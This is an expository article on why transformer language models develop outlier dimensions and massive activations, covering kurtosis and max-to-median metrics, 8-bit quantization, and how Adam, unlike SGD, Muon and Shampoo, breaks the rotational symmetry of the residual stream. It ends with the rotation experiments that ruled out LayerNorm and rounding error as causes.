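# Adam, normalization layers and the origin of outlier dimensions in transformers

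## Coordinates, outliers and how they are measured

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers that revise them. In trained models, the same few entries of the list hold values many times larger than the others for almost any text. These outliers make it hard for engineers to run a model in low-precision arithmetic. They also puzzled interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a network mean, because the architecture seems to give no entry a special role, so large values ought to be spread across all of them.

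Researchers still dispute why the outliers appear. One proposed cause is Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers (the rule that turns the network's errors into changes to its weights), because Adam rescales the change to each weight separately. Other proposed causes are the normalization layers, the attention mechanism, and the fact that some words are far more common than others. Several of these may contribute at once, and papers that seem to contradict each other have sometimes measured different things under the same name.

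### The residual stream and its axes

A transformer keeps one running vector per token, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(\text{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, a list of $d$ numbers called coordinates. $F_\ell$ represents the layer's attention and feed-forward computations, and Norm is a normalization layer that rescales the vector to a standard size before the layer processes it. The width $d$ ranges from several hundred in small models to several thousand in large ones. Researchers also call a coordinate a channel, dimension, feature or neuron, usually meaning the same thing.

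A list of numbers describes a vector only relative to a set of axes, called a basis. If we turn the axes of the plane 45 degrees clockwise, the coordinates of the vector $(5, 0)$ become roughly $(3.5, 3.5)$. The vector's length hasn't changed, but it now has two medium-sized coordinates instead of one large one.

Such a change of basis should not affect what a transformer computes. Layers write to the residual stream through a matrix $W_{out}$ and read from it through a matrix $W_{in}$. Suppose we replace every $W_{out}$ by $R\,W_{out}$ and every $W_{in}$ by $W_{in}R^\top$, where $R$ is any rotation matrix. Because $R^\top R$ is the identity, $W_{in}R^\top R\,W_{out} = W_{in}W_{out}$. The numbers in the residual stream change, but the network computes exactly the same function, as long as its normalization layers don't depend on the axes either. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual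 Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), a research note from the AI company Anthropic, starts from this observation. Since infinitely many choices of axes give the same function, the function itself does not favour the axes that training happened to use.

A large feature should therefore point in some arbitrary direction. The squares of a vector's coordinates add up to its squared length, so if a vector of length $L$ points in a random direction, each of its $d$ coordinates receives $L^2/d$ of the squared length on average, and a typical coordinate has size about $L/\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $L = 30$, that is about 0.95. If the other activations have a size of around 1, someone checking the coordinates one at a time would not notice the feature.

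### A basis, a coordinate and a single number

A model has a privileged basis when activations along its coordinate axes differ systematically from activations along random directions. The term describes the whole set of axes, while an outlier dimension is one coordinate whose values are far larger than those of the others across most tokens and inputs. A massive activation is an individual extreme value in a fixed coordinate, found at only one or a few tokens, typically the first token of the text or a delimiter such as a full stop.

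*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "massive activations". Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state (the residual stream at one layer, over all tokens). In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest was around 2,000, against a median of about 0.2, and at most four of some 40,000 activations were massive. All four were in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. They also found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, using a definition from earlier work, and none of these dimensions held massive activations.

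The separation is less clean in other models. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, plotted the hidden states of GPT2-Medium and found outlying values in certain coordinates at all token positions, with the most extreme values at the first token. The two phenomena appear together there, so a measurement that averages over tokens will mix them. Massive activations also occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the attention but carry little content.

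An outlier dimension implies a privileged basis, since a random rotation would have spread it across many coordinates. A privileged basis does not imply an outlier dimension, and neither does a very large component in the residual stream, because a model can carry a huge, constant component that lies at an angle to every axis. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) examines the average direction of the normalized residual stream over a corpus of text, which is defined without reference to axes. That direction stays constant across text for a given kind of input, and removing or amplifying the stream's component along it changes how readily the gates in the feed-forward layers fire, far more than control interventions of the same size do. The existence of large, stable components and their alignment with single coordinates therefore need separate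 explanations, and the argument about Adam is mostly about the alignment.

### How quantization work brought outliers to light

In an early report, *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) zeroed 48 normalization weights belonging to two coordinates of BERT-base, an older language model. The model's loss (its average prediction error) rose from 2.30 to 4.53, whereas zeroing 48 weights at randomly chosen coordinates left it at 2.31. They had picked the two coordinates because the normalization weights there lay at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. Later papers looked at activations instead of weights.

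Outlier dimensions drew wider attention through *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), which presented a way to run large models with 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit floating-point numbers, roughly halving memory use. Storing values in few bits is called quantization. The most common scheme takes the largest absolute value in a block of numbers, computes the scale factor $s = 127/\max|x|$, multiplies each number by $s$ and rounds to the nearest integer between −127 and 127.

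If the activations in a block lie between −3 and 3, the scale factor is $s = 127/3 \approx 42$, so 0.5 becomes the integer 21 and 0.2 becomes 8. If the block also contains a single value of 60, the scale factor drops to $127/60 \approx 2.1$, so 0.5 becomes 1 and 0.2 becomes 0. All the ordinary activations then map to the 13 integers from −6 to 6, and most of the remaining integers are unused.

Giving each token its own scale factor doesn't help 8-bit arithmetic much, because an outlier dimension puts a large value into nearly every token's vector. Dettmers and colleagues measured the perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of a model with 13 billion parameters. It was 12.45 in 32-bit arithmetic and 16.48 in 8-bit arithmetic with a separate scale factor for each vector. Perplexity returned to 12.45 when they kept the outlier coordinates, about 0.1 percent of the total,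 in 16 bits and everything else in 8.

They also found that in a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a sequence of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlying values, all in just 6 coordinates. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for 7 random coordinates.

Dettmers and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25 percent of layers and at least 6 percent of token positions. These thresholds are practical choices. They set the one for layers so that their smallest model would show a single outlier. Elhage and colleagues used only the magnitude condition and counted every coordinate that ever exceeded 6 in a test batch, which gave 20 to 60 outlier dimensions per typical layer in a model of 200 million parameters and width 1,280. This count isn't directly comparable with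 the 6 coordinates in a model over thirty times as large, because it includes coordinates that are large in only a few layers or at only a few token positions.

### Kurtosis and the max-to-median ratio

To avoid arbitrary thresholds, Elhage and colleagues turned to kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are. They treat the $d$ coordinates of one token's activation vector as $d$ samples from a distribution. In the form that Kaul and colleagues write out, with $\mu$ the mean of the coordinates,

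$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i}(x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i}(x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

The fourth power gives extreme values much more weight, and the denominator cancels the overall scale, so multiplying the vector by ten does not change the kurtosis. A Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) has a kurtosis of 3.

Without a privileged basis, the kurtosis should also be about 3. One can draw a random direction in $d$ dimensions by drawing $d$ independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the result, so a feature that points in a random direction contributes roughly Gaussian coordinates. Sums of independent Gaussian variables are Gaussian, so a vector made up of many such features should have roughly Gaussian coordinates too. Elhage and colleagues found far higher kurtosis in their trained model, but when they applied one fixed random rotation to the same activations, it came out almost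 exactly at 3.

Some papers report excess kurtosis, $\kappa - 3$, which is 0 for a Gaussian. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports an excess kurtosis of 81 for a model with 160 million parameters, equivalent to a plain kurtosis of 84. The difference hardly matters for values this large, but it matters a great deal near the baseline, because a reported value of 3 matches a Gaussian on the plain scale and indicates clearly heavy tails on the excess scale.

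A third quantity also goes by the name. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first compute for every coordinate $j$ its root-mean-square (RMS) size over all $n$ tokens, and only then compare the coordinates:

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_{t,j}^2}, \qquad \text{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

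They do not subtract a mean. The result is 1 if all coordinates have the same RMS size, and it approaches $d$ if one coordinate is much larger than the rest. A healthy model has a value near 1 on this scale and near 3 on the per-token scale.

He and colleagues also use the max-to-median ratio, the largest absolute coordinate of a token's vector divided by the median absolute coordinate, averaged over tokens:

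$$\text{MMR} = \text{mean}_t\left(\frac{\max_j |x_{t,j}|}{\text{median}_j |x_{t,j}|}\right)$$

It is closer to what spoils quantization, and it has no upper limit.

### A worked example

Kaul and colleagues model an activation vector as Gaussian noise plus one spike. If we draw 1,000 coordinates from a standard Gaussian and add 30 to one of them, the average fourth power is about $(999 \times 3 + 30^4)/1{,}000 \approx 813$. The variance is about $1 + 900/1{,}000 = 1.9$, and its square is 3.61. The kurtosis is therefore about $813/3.61 \approx 225$, compared with 3 without the spike. The exact formula that Kaul and colleagues derive gives 226.

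Rotating the vector at random spreads the spike of 30 over all 1,000 coordinates, with a typical size of 0.95 in each. Added to the noise, this gives Gaussian values with variance 1.9, and the kurtosis returns to about 3. The rotation doesn't change the vector's length, and the large component is still there.

The table extends the example to many tokens. All values are approximate.

| Activations with 1,000 coordinates | Per-token kurtosis | Excess kurtosis | Kurtosis of per-coordinate RMS | Max-to-median ratio |
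|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise alone | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 30 added to one coordinate at every token | 225 | 222 | 225 | 44 |
| The same vectors after one random rotation | 3 | 0 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 30 added to one coordinate at one token in 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5 |

The last row is a mild massive activation, and none of the four averages detects it, although the kurtosis at the affected token is 225. Real massive activations are much larger. Raising the spike from 30 to 10,000, still at one token in 1,000, increases the RMS-based kurtosis to about 980, close to its maximum, because squaring lets that single token dominate its coordinate's average. A high RMS-based kurtosis can therefore come from either an outlier dimension or a single extreme value per sequence.

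### What the numbers can and cannot show

A kurtosis well above 3 is good evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 is only weak evidence against one. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each coordinate represented its own meaningful quantity, and each quantity happened to follow a bell curve, the basis would be clearly privileged but the kurtosis would still be 3. They consider this unlikely, since many researchers expect features to be sparse, meaning zero most of the time and sizeable now and then, which produces heavy tails. That expectation is an intuition, and kurtosis can't be used to test it. A kurtosis of 3 also doesn't rule out a large direction, as the third row of the table shows, or rare spikes that were diluted by averaging over tokens.

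Comparing values between papers is risky even when the formula is the same. The kurtosis of a vector with one dominant coordinate can't go much above its width $d$, so wider models can score higher just because they are wider. In the GPT-2-style models that Kaul and colleagues trained, the kurtosis at the first token was 820 at width 1,024 and 1,657 at width 2,048. Both values are about 80 percent of the width, so the two models are about equally close to their ceilings. Kurtosis also depends on token position. The reduction from 1,657 to 3.1 in Kaul and colleagues' abstract is for the first token, and the same baseline model had a kurtosis of 352 at the remaining tokens.

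The max-to-median ratio can also mislead, because the median changes during training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, describe from training runs how the median can fall faster than the largest coordinate, so that the ratio rises while the outlier shrinks. They therefore track the size of the single coordinate, the ratio, and the RMS of the token's whole vector separately. They also point out that the absolute thresholds of Sun and colleagues don't transfer to small models, which show the same pattern at lower values. This affects much of the evidence about causes, since most controlled experiments use small models.

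### SGD, Adam and the normalization layers

Training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ in many small steps. At step $t$ the gradient $g_t$ gives, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, moves against the gradient with a step size $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t$$

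A common variant, SGD with momentum, puts a running average of past gradients in place of $g_t$. Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

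All of these operations, including the square, the root and the division, apply to each weight separately. Typical settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. The terms $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are the two averages, corrected for starting at zero. AdamW, a widely used version, also subtracts $\eta\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}$ at every step. This weight decay pulls all weights towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

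If two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.001, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second. Under Adam, $\hat m_t$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ equals its absolute value, so their quotient is 1 and both weights move by $\eta$ each step. Adam "divides each coordinate by its own gradient scale" (*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, 2026), where a "coordinate" is a single weight, so its path depends on the axes in which the computer stores the weights. Optimizers that rescale each weight separately, such as Adam, RMSProp (roughly Adam with $\beta_1 = 0$) and Adafactor, are called diagonal optimizers.

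Normalization layers act during the network's own computation. LayerNorm takes one token's vector $x$, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned gain $\gamma_i$ and a learned bias $b_i$ to each coordinate:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b_i$$

RMSNorm, which Meta's Llama models use, drops the mean and the bias:

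$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}$$

RMSNorm also comes in simpler forms. Elhage and colleagues replaced the $d$ separate gains with a single learned gain for all coordinates, and He and colleagues also tested a version with no gain, which only rescales every vector to length $\sqrt{d}$. Rotating a vector leaves its RMS unchanged, so both forms work identically in any rotated set of axes. LayerNorm depends on the choice of axes through both the mean of the coordinates and the separate gains, while the usual RMSNorm depends on it only through the gains.

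## Why Adam treats coordinates as special and SGD and Muon do not

Adam is suspected of causing outlier dimensions because it breaks a symmetry at the first training step. A transformer with a single gain in each normalization layer computes the same function in any rotated set of axes, and its random starting weights favour no direction. SGD preserves this symmetry at every step, so it gives large features no tendency to line up with the coordinate axes.

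### Rotating the whole network

Rotating the residual stream leaves the network's function unchanged only if the rotation $R$ is applied to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (Jackson, 2023) notes that these include the embeddings (the table of vectors that tokens start from), which write to the stream, and the final matrix, which reads from it to produce predictions. $R$ can be any orthogonal matrix, including one with a reflection.

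Elhage and colleagues make this point for any invertible linear map, not only for rotations. That is correct for the reading and writing matrices alone, but with normalization it holds for fewer maps. For example, a map that doubles the first coordinate lengthens the vector $(1, 0)$ by a factor of 2, the vector $(1, 1)$ by a factor of 1.58, and $(0, 1)$ not at all. RMSNorm divides by the length, so it would shrink the stretched vectors by different factors, and no fixed change to the later weights can make up for a factor that varies from token to token. Rotations avoid this problem because they preserve every length.

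The symmetry covers only the residual stream. Inside a feed-forward layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Lau and Su (2026) point out in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* that one can reorder these neurons without changing the output but can't rotate them. It is therefore unsurprising when individual neurons in that layer have a special role.

The starting weights are usually drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero. The probability of a draw depends only on the sum of the squared weights, which rotation does not change, so a rotated starting point is as likely as the original. Any particular draw will be slightly larger in some directions than in others, but those directions are random.

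### Why SGD keeps the symmetry

Let $W$ be a matrix that writes to the residual stream and $G$ the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to it. In the rotated copy of the network the matrix is $\tilde W = RW$, and the copy's loss is $\tilde L(\tilde W) = L(R^\top \tilde W)$. By the chain rule, the copy's gradient is

$$\tilde G = R\,G.$$

One step of SGD on the copy therefore gives

$$\tilde W - \eta\,\tilde G = RW - \eta RG = R\,(W - \eta G),$$

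which is the rotated version of what the original network has after its own step. The same reasoning applies to the next step and all later ones, provided both networks train on the same data in the same order. For a matrix that reads from the stream, $R^\top$ multiplies from the right and the calculation is otherwise the same. Momentum changes nothing, because it is a weighted sum of past gradients that have all turned by the same $R$, and weight decay only shrinks the matrix by a constant factor. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, call an optimizer with this property rotation-equivariant.

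The last equation also fails for general linear maps. If $\tilde W = AW$ for an invertible $A$, the gradient becomes $A^{-\top}G$, and the updated weights equal $A(W-\eta G)$ for every gradient only if $A^{-\top} = A$, meaning $A$ is orthogonal.

Under SGD, two starting points that differ by a rotation are equally likely and lead to end points that differ by the same rotation. Every rotated version of a trained network is therefore as likely an outcome of training as the network itself, so a large feature can line up with a coordinate axis only by chance. In 1,000 dimensions, the probability that a random direction has at least half of its squared length in a single coordinate is below one in $10^{100}$.

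### Adam's first step

Adam's $v_t$ is a running average of the squares of the individual gradient entries. Rotating a vector and then squaring its entries gives a different result from squaring first and then rotating, so neither the copy's $v_t$ nor its step is a rotated version of the original's.

The first step shows this most clearly. The corrections for starting at zero cancel the factors $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$, which leaves $\hat m_1 = g$ and $\hat v_1 = g^2$, and the update is

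$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon}.$$

Since $\epsilon$ is tiny, every weight with a noticeable gradient moves by almost exactly $\eta$, and only the sign of its gradient matters.

If two weights have the gradient $(3, 4)$, Adam steps along $(1, 1)$, leaving out the minus sign and the learning rate. Rotating the axes so that the first one points along the gradient changes the gradient's coordinates to $(5, 0)$. Adam's step is then $(1, 0)$, which is $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the original frame. The loss surface and the starting point are the same, but the two steps differ in direction by about 8 degrees and in length by a factor of 1.41. SGD would step along $(3, 4)$ in both cases.

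The angle can be much larger than eight degrees. Suppose a gradient has 1,000 entries, one equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.001. Adam's first step changes all 1,000 coordinates by the same amount, so its direction is about 86 degrees away from the gradient. If we rotated the coordinates so that the first axis pointed along the gradient, the angle would be zero.

Adam does commute with reorderings of the coordinates and with sign flips. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) contains a short proof that it commutes with no other rotation. If a gradient lies entirely in one coordinate and is far larger than $\epsilon$, Adam's step is the unit vector along that axis, and rotating the step gives some unit vector $u$. Rotating the gradient first gives the step $\text{sign}(u)$. The two agree only if every entry of $u$ is −1, 0 or 1, and since $u$ has length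 1, exactly one entry is then nonzero. A rotation that commutes with Adam must therefore map every axis onto an axis.

In later steps $\hat v_t$ averages over many noisy gradients, so Adam no longer moves every weight by the full $\eta$, but it still scales each weight's step separately. A smaller learning rate doesn't remove this dependence on coordinates either. Jackson shows that with very large batches and a very small learning rate, Adam turns into sign descent, which takes steps like $(1, 1)$ throughout training.

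### Evidence that the difference matters in training

In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Devender Singh tested the derivation on a small transformer that learned addition modulo 47. He used a related symmetry inside each attention head, whose query and key matrices can be rotated together without changing the output. He trained pairs of networks that initially computed the same function but had their query and key matrices rotated relative to each other. After one step of Adam, the outputs of the two networks differed by four orders of magnitude more than those of a control pair, whose weights differed only by a perturbation of about $10^{-7}$. By the end of training, the products of the query and key matrices were 56 percent apart. The rotated pair stayed as close as the control pair under SGD and under a variant of Adam that divides all entries by one shared number. This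 variant keeps momentum and an adaptive step size, so Adam breaks the symmetry through its separate divisor for each weight.

Even a small rotation of the data can change what a network learns with Adam. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained a two-layer network to separate two classes of points in the plane. With Adam, the network learned a bent boundary close to the best possible one. When they rotated the data by less than 6 degrees, it learned a straight line, which was worse than the line gradient descent finds. They built this toy problem to show the effect.

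Maes and colleagues trained more realistic models with a version of Adam that rotates the gradients, computes the step in the rotated space, and rotates the step back. A random rotation across all the weights slowed training by 16 percent for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and by 96 percent for a small image transformer. The rotation made Adam's divisors more similar across weights, so Adam adapted less to each one. Adam apparently benefits from the standard axes. However, these rotations mix weights from different layers, which a rotation of the residual stream never does, so the slowdown doesn't measure the effect of removing a privileged basis there.

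### Muon, Shampoo and SOAP

Muon works on a weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average $M$ of the matrix's gradients and uses the singular value decomposition $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold perpendicular output and input directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the strength with which $M$ connects each pair. Muon sets all the nonzero strengths to 1:

$$M = U\Sigma V^\top \;\mapsto\; UV^\top, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,UV^\top.$$

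Muon evens out the strengths of directions taken from the gradients themselves, whereas Adam evens out the sizes of individual entries. If we rotate the residual stream, the average for a writing matrix becomes $RM = (RU)\Sigma V^\top$. This is still a valid decomposition because the columns of $RU$ are perpendicular unit vectors, so the new update is $(RU)V^\top = R\,(UV^\top)$, which is the old update rotated by $R$. *PolarAdamW* (2026) gives the same derivation for rotations on both sides. For the gradient $(3, 4)$, written as a matrix with one column, Muon's rule gives the step $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the original coordinates, whichever frame we use to compute it.

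Computing an exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of a Newton–Schulz iteration. *How Much Orthogonalization Does Muon Need?* (2026) describes how each round replaces the strengths $\Sigma$ with a polynomial $a\Sigma + b\Sigma^3 + c\Sigma^5$ and leaves $U$ and $V$ unchanged. The strengths may end up only near 1, but the rotation property doesn't depend on their exact values, so it holds for any number of rounds, apart from rounding errors.

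Shampoo, an older optimizer, accumulates two matrices, $\mathcal{L} = \sum GG^\top$ and $\mathcal{R} = \sum G^\top G$, and computes the update

$$(\mathcal{L}+\lambda I)^{-1/4}\,G\,(\mathcal{R}+\lambda I)^{-1/4},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. When $G$ becomes $RG$, $\mathcal{L}$ becomes $R\mathcal{L}R^\top$ and $\mathcal{R}$ doesn't change. The power of $\mathcal{L}$ turns in the same way, the inner $R^\top R$ cancels, and the whole update picks up a single $R$ on the left.

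SOAP uses Adam without treating the stream's standard coordinates as special. It finds the eigenvectors of Shampoo's two matrices, expresses the gradient in those axes, runs Adam there and rotates the update back. If we rotate the stream, the eigenvectors rotate with it, so the gradient's entries in those axes stay the same. The order and signs of the eigenvectors are arbitrary, but Adam commutes with reordering and sign changes. Dividing entry by entry therefore breaks the symmetry only when the axes are fixed instead of moving with the gradients. Choosing axes from the gradients may also help training. When Maes and colleagues ran Adam in axes taken from each layer's gradient and refreshed every 200 steps, GPT-2 trained faster than in the standard axes.

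### What still breaks the symmetry without Adam

Replacing Adam with Muon does not make a standard transformer symmetric. The most obvious remaining asymmetry comes from normalization layers that have a separate gain for each coordinate. The gradient for gain $i$ is a sum, over tokens, of the normalized coordinate $i$ times the loss gradient at that coordinate. Such coordinate-by-coordinate products don't rotate with the vectors they are computed from, for the same reason that squares don't. So although the gains all start at 1, even plain SGD makes them unequal in a way that depends on the axes. LayerNorm's learned bias doesn't cause this problem under SGD, because it is a vector that rotates with the residual stream. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined Muon with a single gain per normalization layer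 to remove this source of asymmetry.

LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean, which removes the vector's component along the direction $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$. The network is therefore no longer symmetric under all rotations, but it remains symmetric under those that leave this direction fixed. Because the direction makes the same angle with every coordinate axis, mean subtraction alone does not favor aligning a feature with any particular coordinate.

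Many training recipes that use Muon keep Adam for the embeddings. Lau and Su suggest this is because a simple Newton–Schulz iteration works poorly on embedding matrices, which have one row per vocabulary item and are much taller than they are wide. Each row is a vector in the residual stream, so Adam's entry-by-entry division reintroduces the preferred axes where the stream begins. Lau and Su propose rescaling each row by a factor that depends only on its length. This still adapts the step separately for rare and common tokens, and if the residual stream is rotated, the update rotates with it.

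Floating-point arithmetic also depends on the axes, because the computer rounds each coordinate separately. Adding a small number to a large one loses digits of the small one, so a model might gain precision by keeping large and small features in different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues attribute this hypothesis to Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein. They tested it by rotating the weights of a trained model and by training other models with fixed rotations built in.

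### From broken symmetry to huge coordinates

The symmetry argument is much stronger as evidence that SGD does not cause systematic alignment with the coordinates than as evidence that Adam does. An intact symmetry rules out such alignment, but breaking the symmetry, as Adam does, only makes alignment possible and doesn't determine what form it would take.

In the two-dimensional example, the gradient pointed along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and Adam's step along $(0.71, 0.71)$, which is farther from the axes and spreads the change more evenly. An update whose entries all have the same size has a kurtosis of about 1, compared with 3 for a random direction. Judging by single steps alone, one could just as well expect Adam to produce activations with unusually light tails, which would also count as a privileged basis.

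Adam also works identically when we reorder the coordinates, so its update rule gives coordinate 1415 no advantage over coordinate 12. If only a handful of several thousand coordinates become huge, chance differences in the starting weights or the data must select them, and some feedback during training must amplify those differences. Retraining with a new random seed should then put the outliers in different places. The symmetry argument doesn't explain what the feedback is or why it should favour a few coordinates over many. A theory of how coordinates grow under Adam has to explain both.

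## The interpretability experiments that pointed to Adam

Interpretability researchers settled on Adam after testing two other explanations that had already been proposed. In *basic facts about language model internals 1*, a survey of the GPT-2 family, researchers at the AI company Conjecture followed 64 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2 model through its layers. Two stood out at every token and after every layer, one with large positive values and the other with large negative ones. The team suspected LayerNorm, whose learned gains and biases also contain outliers, while the model's other weights look nearly Gaussian. They also wondered whether the cause was a numerical artifact. Nanda and Silverstein's rounding hypothesis is a more specific version of that idea.

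Elhage and colleagues took up both suspicions in March 2023. They asked why outliers line up with single coordinates, leaving aside what the outliers represent. Their model had only 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, so retraining it took little compute. Dettmers had suggested that outliers appear only inconsistently in models that small, but a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions, which was enough to work with. The model's activations had high kurtosis that disappeared under a random rotation, so something in the model or its training had to depend on the coordinate axes.

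### Normalization without axes

LayerNorm was the natural place to start because it is the one notable step in a standard transformer's forward pass that depends on the axes of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues trained a second model with single-gain RMSNorm, which has no preferred axes, and it performed as well as the first. If LayerNorm's mean subtraction or separate gains had produced the outliers, the kurtosis should have dropped to about 3. It stayed roughly the same, and if anything the tails were heavier.

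This rules out only LayerNorm's dependence on the axes as the cause. The replacement layer still divides each token's vector by its size, which might encourage large values to form even though it favours no coordinate over another. Testing this would require a model with no normalization.

The swap to single-gain RMSNorm also left rounding as the only part of the model's computation that depended on the axes, so the rounding hypothesis could be tested with rotations.

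### Rounding errors

Computers store each number with a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 16-bit format, the representable numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 0.5 apart, so 1,000 + 0.2 rounds to 1,000. Between 16 and 32, they are only about 0.016 apart.

Suppose the residual stream carries a feature of size 1,000. If the feature occupies one coordinate, small contributions to that coordinate are lost to rounding, but the other 1,279 coordinates are unaffected. If the feature points in a random direction, it adds about 28 to every coordinate, which causes a small rounding error in each. The total squared error is about the same in both cases, because rounding error grows in proportion to the number. But when the feature has its own coordinate, the error falls along the feature itself, where it hardly matters, whereas with a random direction the error disturbs all the small features.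 Training might therefore favour models that give each large feature its own coordinate.

Elhage and colleagues first checked whether a trained model depends on such an arrangement. They multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream by the same random rotation. This spread the large features over all coordinates, but with exact arithmetic the model's predictions would stay the same. In practice the rotation raised the loss on average, by an amount they call "absolutely tiny" compared with the baseline loss of about 3.02 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms). Retraining the model from a different random seed changed the loss much more.

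Rotating this model's residual stream and weights together barely affected it, even though its basis was strongly privileged. The axes matter for the statistics of its activations but have almost no bearing on what it computes. A privileged basis therefore doesn't imply, as people sometimes assume, that a trained model would break under such a rotation.

However, the test covers only the finished model. Training also requires gradients, whose entries can differ by many orders of magnitude, and rounding during their calculation could push features towards the axes even if this doesn't help the finished model.

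### Training with rotations built in

To examine training, Elhage and colleagues trained two models that apply random rotations to the activations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They drew the rotations at the start and kept them fixed. Each rotation is directly next to a full matrix multiplication, so it doesn't change which functions the model can express.

In the shared-rotation model, every layer uses the same rotation $R$. A layer computes $W_{out}z$ and writes $R\,W_{out}z$ to the residual stream, and every later layer multiplies the stream by $R^\top$ before applying its own reading matrix. Only the $W$ matrices are trained. The layers therefore work in their own basis, which Elhage and colleagues call the computation basis, rather than in the stream's.

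The rotation cancels wherever a writing matrix meets a reading matrix, so with exact arithmetic the loss would depend on the stored weights exactly as in the unrotated model, and the gradients and Adam's steps would be the same. The rotation does change the coordinates in which the computer adds up the layers' contributions. The outliers should therefore line up with the coordinates of the stream if rounding in those sums caused the alignment, and with the computation basis if the cause acts on the stored weights.

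The outliers lined up with the computation basis. The kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 3, but after the rotation back, just before the feed-forward layers, the tails were about as heavy as in the ordinary model. Elhage and colleagues consider this strong evidence against the rounding hypothesis, and it is strong evidence against the version that Nanda and Silverstein proposed. It doesn't rule out a narrower version, in which the outliers come from rounding the stored weights and their gradients. The computer does that rounding in the computation basis, where the outliers appeared.

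In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write has its own random rotation. The kurtosis in the stream was again almost exactly 3. This time the outliers also nearly vanished in front of the feed-forward layers, apart from small tails that were most visible in the early layers.

Adam still trained this model and still rescaled every stored weight separately, but coordinate 5 of one matrix now corresponded to a different direction in the stream from coordinate 5 of any other matrix. In 1,280 dimensions, a random direction has a component of only about 0.03 along any given axis, so one layer's bias toward its own axes barely shows up in the axes of the other layers. In an ordinary transformer, all layers share their axes. If one layer writes a little more into coordinate 5, every other layer has weights attached to that same coordinate, and the biases can add up. Elhage and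 colleagues say the layers are "colluding" to establish the outliers. A single layer has a small effect, and most of the total effect appears only when many layers work in the same basis. They didn't work out how the effect accumulates.

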